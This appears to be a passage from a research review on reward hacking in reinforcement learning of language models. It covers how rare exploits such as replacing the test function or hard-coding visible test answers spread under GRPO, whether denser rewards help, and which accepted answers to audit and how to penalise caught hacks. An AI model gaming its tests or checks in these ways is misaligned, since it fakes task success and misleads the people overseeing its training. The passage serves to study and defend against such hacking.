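Hacking also began earlier with more rollouts per problem. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. When a hack is the only accepted attempt in its group, its advantage is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Larger groups have the same effect on rare correct solutions, so whether they help depends on whether hacks or correct solutions are more common and which spread more easily to other problems.

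### Exploits that start almost absent

An exploit can take over even if it is rare at first. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a coding environment where a model can replace the test function, as in one of the SimHack environments. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. The exploit began to spread after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and by step 200 the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. Models trained without the loophole stayed near zero, so the training reward must have caused the change.

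At 256 rollouts per step, 0.09% is about one attempt every four steps. That is much less than the 1.92 rewards per step at which models learned the least exposed string in the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues. The two studies used different learning rates and updated different parts of the model, so a level of exposure that is safe in one may not be safe in the other.

Some exploits are too rare to matter in a run of ordinary length. Before fine-tuning, the model that Lyu and colleagues used produced exploit strings in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about 0.01%. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the model would receive only one reward for an exploit every 36 steps. In the three runs without planted exploits, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. They also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning data with about 1% hacking examples was enough to make hacking return during reinforcement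 learning.

The starting rate of hacking is also only a rough guide to timing. Deng and colleagues cite Jessica Li's 2026 post for Prime Intellect, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, as evidence that the initial frequency of hacking is informative about its onset. But in their own runs, a policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset. This is compatible with the result from Lyu and colleagues, who use exposure to rank exploits within one policy and training setup, while Deng and colleagues compare different policies and setups.

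A rare exploit may also spread faster than a common one. In the environment with visible example tests, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and deliberate hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. This is probably because hard-coding the visible answers works on any problem, while a wrong program is specific to its problem. Correct solutions have the same disadvantage, since learning one algorithm helps with only some of the other problems.

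Honest success can even help an exploit spread. If a program solves the problem and also replaces the test function, its reward reinforces both behaviors. After training in the environment used by Wong and colleagues, about 14% of test answers did both. This is a clear case of positive leakage, and making the problems easier wouldn't remove it.

### Do denser rewards prevent hacking?

If reward hacking is more common when few honest attempts earn anything, partial credit should reduce it. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports such a reduction in 600 training runs that varied three properties of the reward in small custom environments. Dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, though the paper's table gives the effect on hacking frequency as −0.187, which suggests percentage points. A reward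 better aligned with the true objective reduced hacking by 31.2%.

Part of the apparent effect of reward density may come from how hacking was measured. The hacking rates appear to come from the paper's automatic detectors, which flag signs such as sudden jumps in reward. One detector compares the training reward with the true objective over windows of 50 steps. A sparse reward is almost always zero, with a few sudden jumps, so it could trigger these detectors more often even if the agent behaved the same way. To rule this out, people would have to label episodes from both conditions without seeing the rewards.

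The paper also contains inconsistencies. It describes this experiment as using five custom environments but lists only three. It reports one effect of 0.67 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.003, but the p-value should be far smaller with 600 independent runs split evenly. The runs may have been grouped, but the evidence is weaker than the headline number of runs suggests.

Wong and colleagues made a more direct comparison for language models. In one version, a program earned the reward only if it passed every test, and in the other it earned credit for each test it passed. With partial credit, models found their first hack at about the same time, and hacking then spread slightly more slowly, though the delay wasn't statistically significant. The final amount of hacking was nearly the same.

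The first 50 hacks had lower advantages with partial credit, which the researchers attribute to the higher average reward. But a higher average does not always lower the advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one of 16 attempts is a hack with a reward of 1. Its advantage is 3.87 whether the failures all earn 0 or all earn 0.5. The advantage falls only when partial credit separates better failures from worse ones. If five failures earn 0, five earn 0.3 and five earn 0.6, it falls to 2.25, though the hack still earns the most.

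### Which accepted answers are worth checking?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record can't show which accepted answers are hacks, because the prompts, answers and rewards would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. A person or another program can recognize hacks only by using outside knowledge of what a correct answer is. Such audits are usually too expensive to run on every answer, so the designer has to choose which ones to check.

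Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, recommend auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers first. They assume one verifier that uses few resources and runs on every answer, and a reliable one that uses more and is kept for audits. Like any success under GRPO, an unchecked hack has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, with the variance calculated using a divisor of 15, the advantage is 3.75 for a lone pass among ordinary failures and 0.97 for each pass when there are eight. If catching a hack reverses its advantage, checking a lone pass changes the update almost four times as much as checking one of eight. Li and colleagues prove that this order is the best among methods that check whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check does not become more valuable as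 the number of passes rises, which could be false if most hacks were in groups where nearly every answer passes.

### Why a caught hack needs a penalty

The obvious response to a caught hack is to give it the same reward as any other failure. The table shows the effect on a group with four hacks and 12 failures. It uses the rewards from Li and colleagues' programming task, which are 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for a well-formed failure.

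| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward | Hack's advantage | Failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not caught | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Caught, counted as failures | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught and penalized | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Counting the hacks as failures makes all 16 rewards in the group equal, so the group produces no update. Hacks in unchecked groups still receive the full reward. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, giving each hack a reward of $2b-a$ exactly reverses the update that the hacks would otherwise have produced.

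If the group also contained one correct answer, counting the hacks as failures would give that answer an advantage of +3.75 and every other answer −0.25. This treatment therefore discourages hacks only when the group contains an honest success, and no more than it discourages ordinary failures. Groups on hard problems often contain no honest success, so a penalty for hacks matters most where success is rare.

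The experiments support both recommendations. Li and colleagues used the environment of Wong and colleagues. They started with a Qwen3-4B model that already hacked in 24% of rollouts and trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 groups per step.

| Groups checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacking in the last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| 8 random groups | 0.5 | 42% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
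| Random groups, up to a third of all passes | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |

Neither the choice of groups nor the penalty was enough alone. When the researchers checked a third of all passes, starting with the groups that had the fewest, hacking nearly disappeared within about 10 steps in all three seeds. This took about half as many checks as random order, because the number of checks was a fixed share of the passes and there were fewer passes once hacking stopped.

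The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the simpler policy, in which a model that writes code patches receives zero reward for a detected hack. A second model examined every submission that passed the tests, though it could still miss some hacks. When Li and colleagues checked every pass and counted hacks as failures, hacking in the last 10 steps was 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs, but it disappeared with the penalty. Beam's developers also ran the tests in a separate environment and removed files that could reveal the reference solution, so zero reward was only one of several defenses against hacking.

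When Li and colleagues checked 20% of passes, hacking stayed below 0.3%, but when they checked only 10%, it reached 40% and 45% in two runs. With 10% of passes checked, a much heavier penalty of −11.5 worked for about 15 steps, but hacking then returned. Too many hacks remained unchecked, and their rewards outweighed the penalties.

Random audits can also suppress hacking if the penalty for each caught hack is scaled up to make up for unchecked answers. Li and colleagues tested this on a second task, where a model writes arithmetic expressions, and set the penalties so that the average reward matched a full audit. Hacking was suppressed, but the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than when the groups to check were chosen by number of passes, probably because the large, occasional penalties made the updates too noisy. Choosing groups by number of passes kept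 accuracy within about two points of a full audit with 28% as many checks.

All these results assume that the expensive verifier is right. Its errors do the most damage in groups with few passes, because those groups contain the model's rare correct solutions. If the verifier rejects the only correct answer among 16, the penalty changes that answer's advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, and the update makes the model less likely to produce it again.
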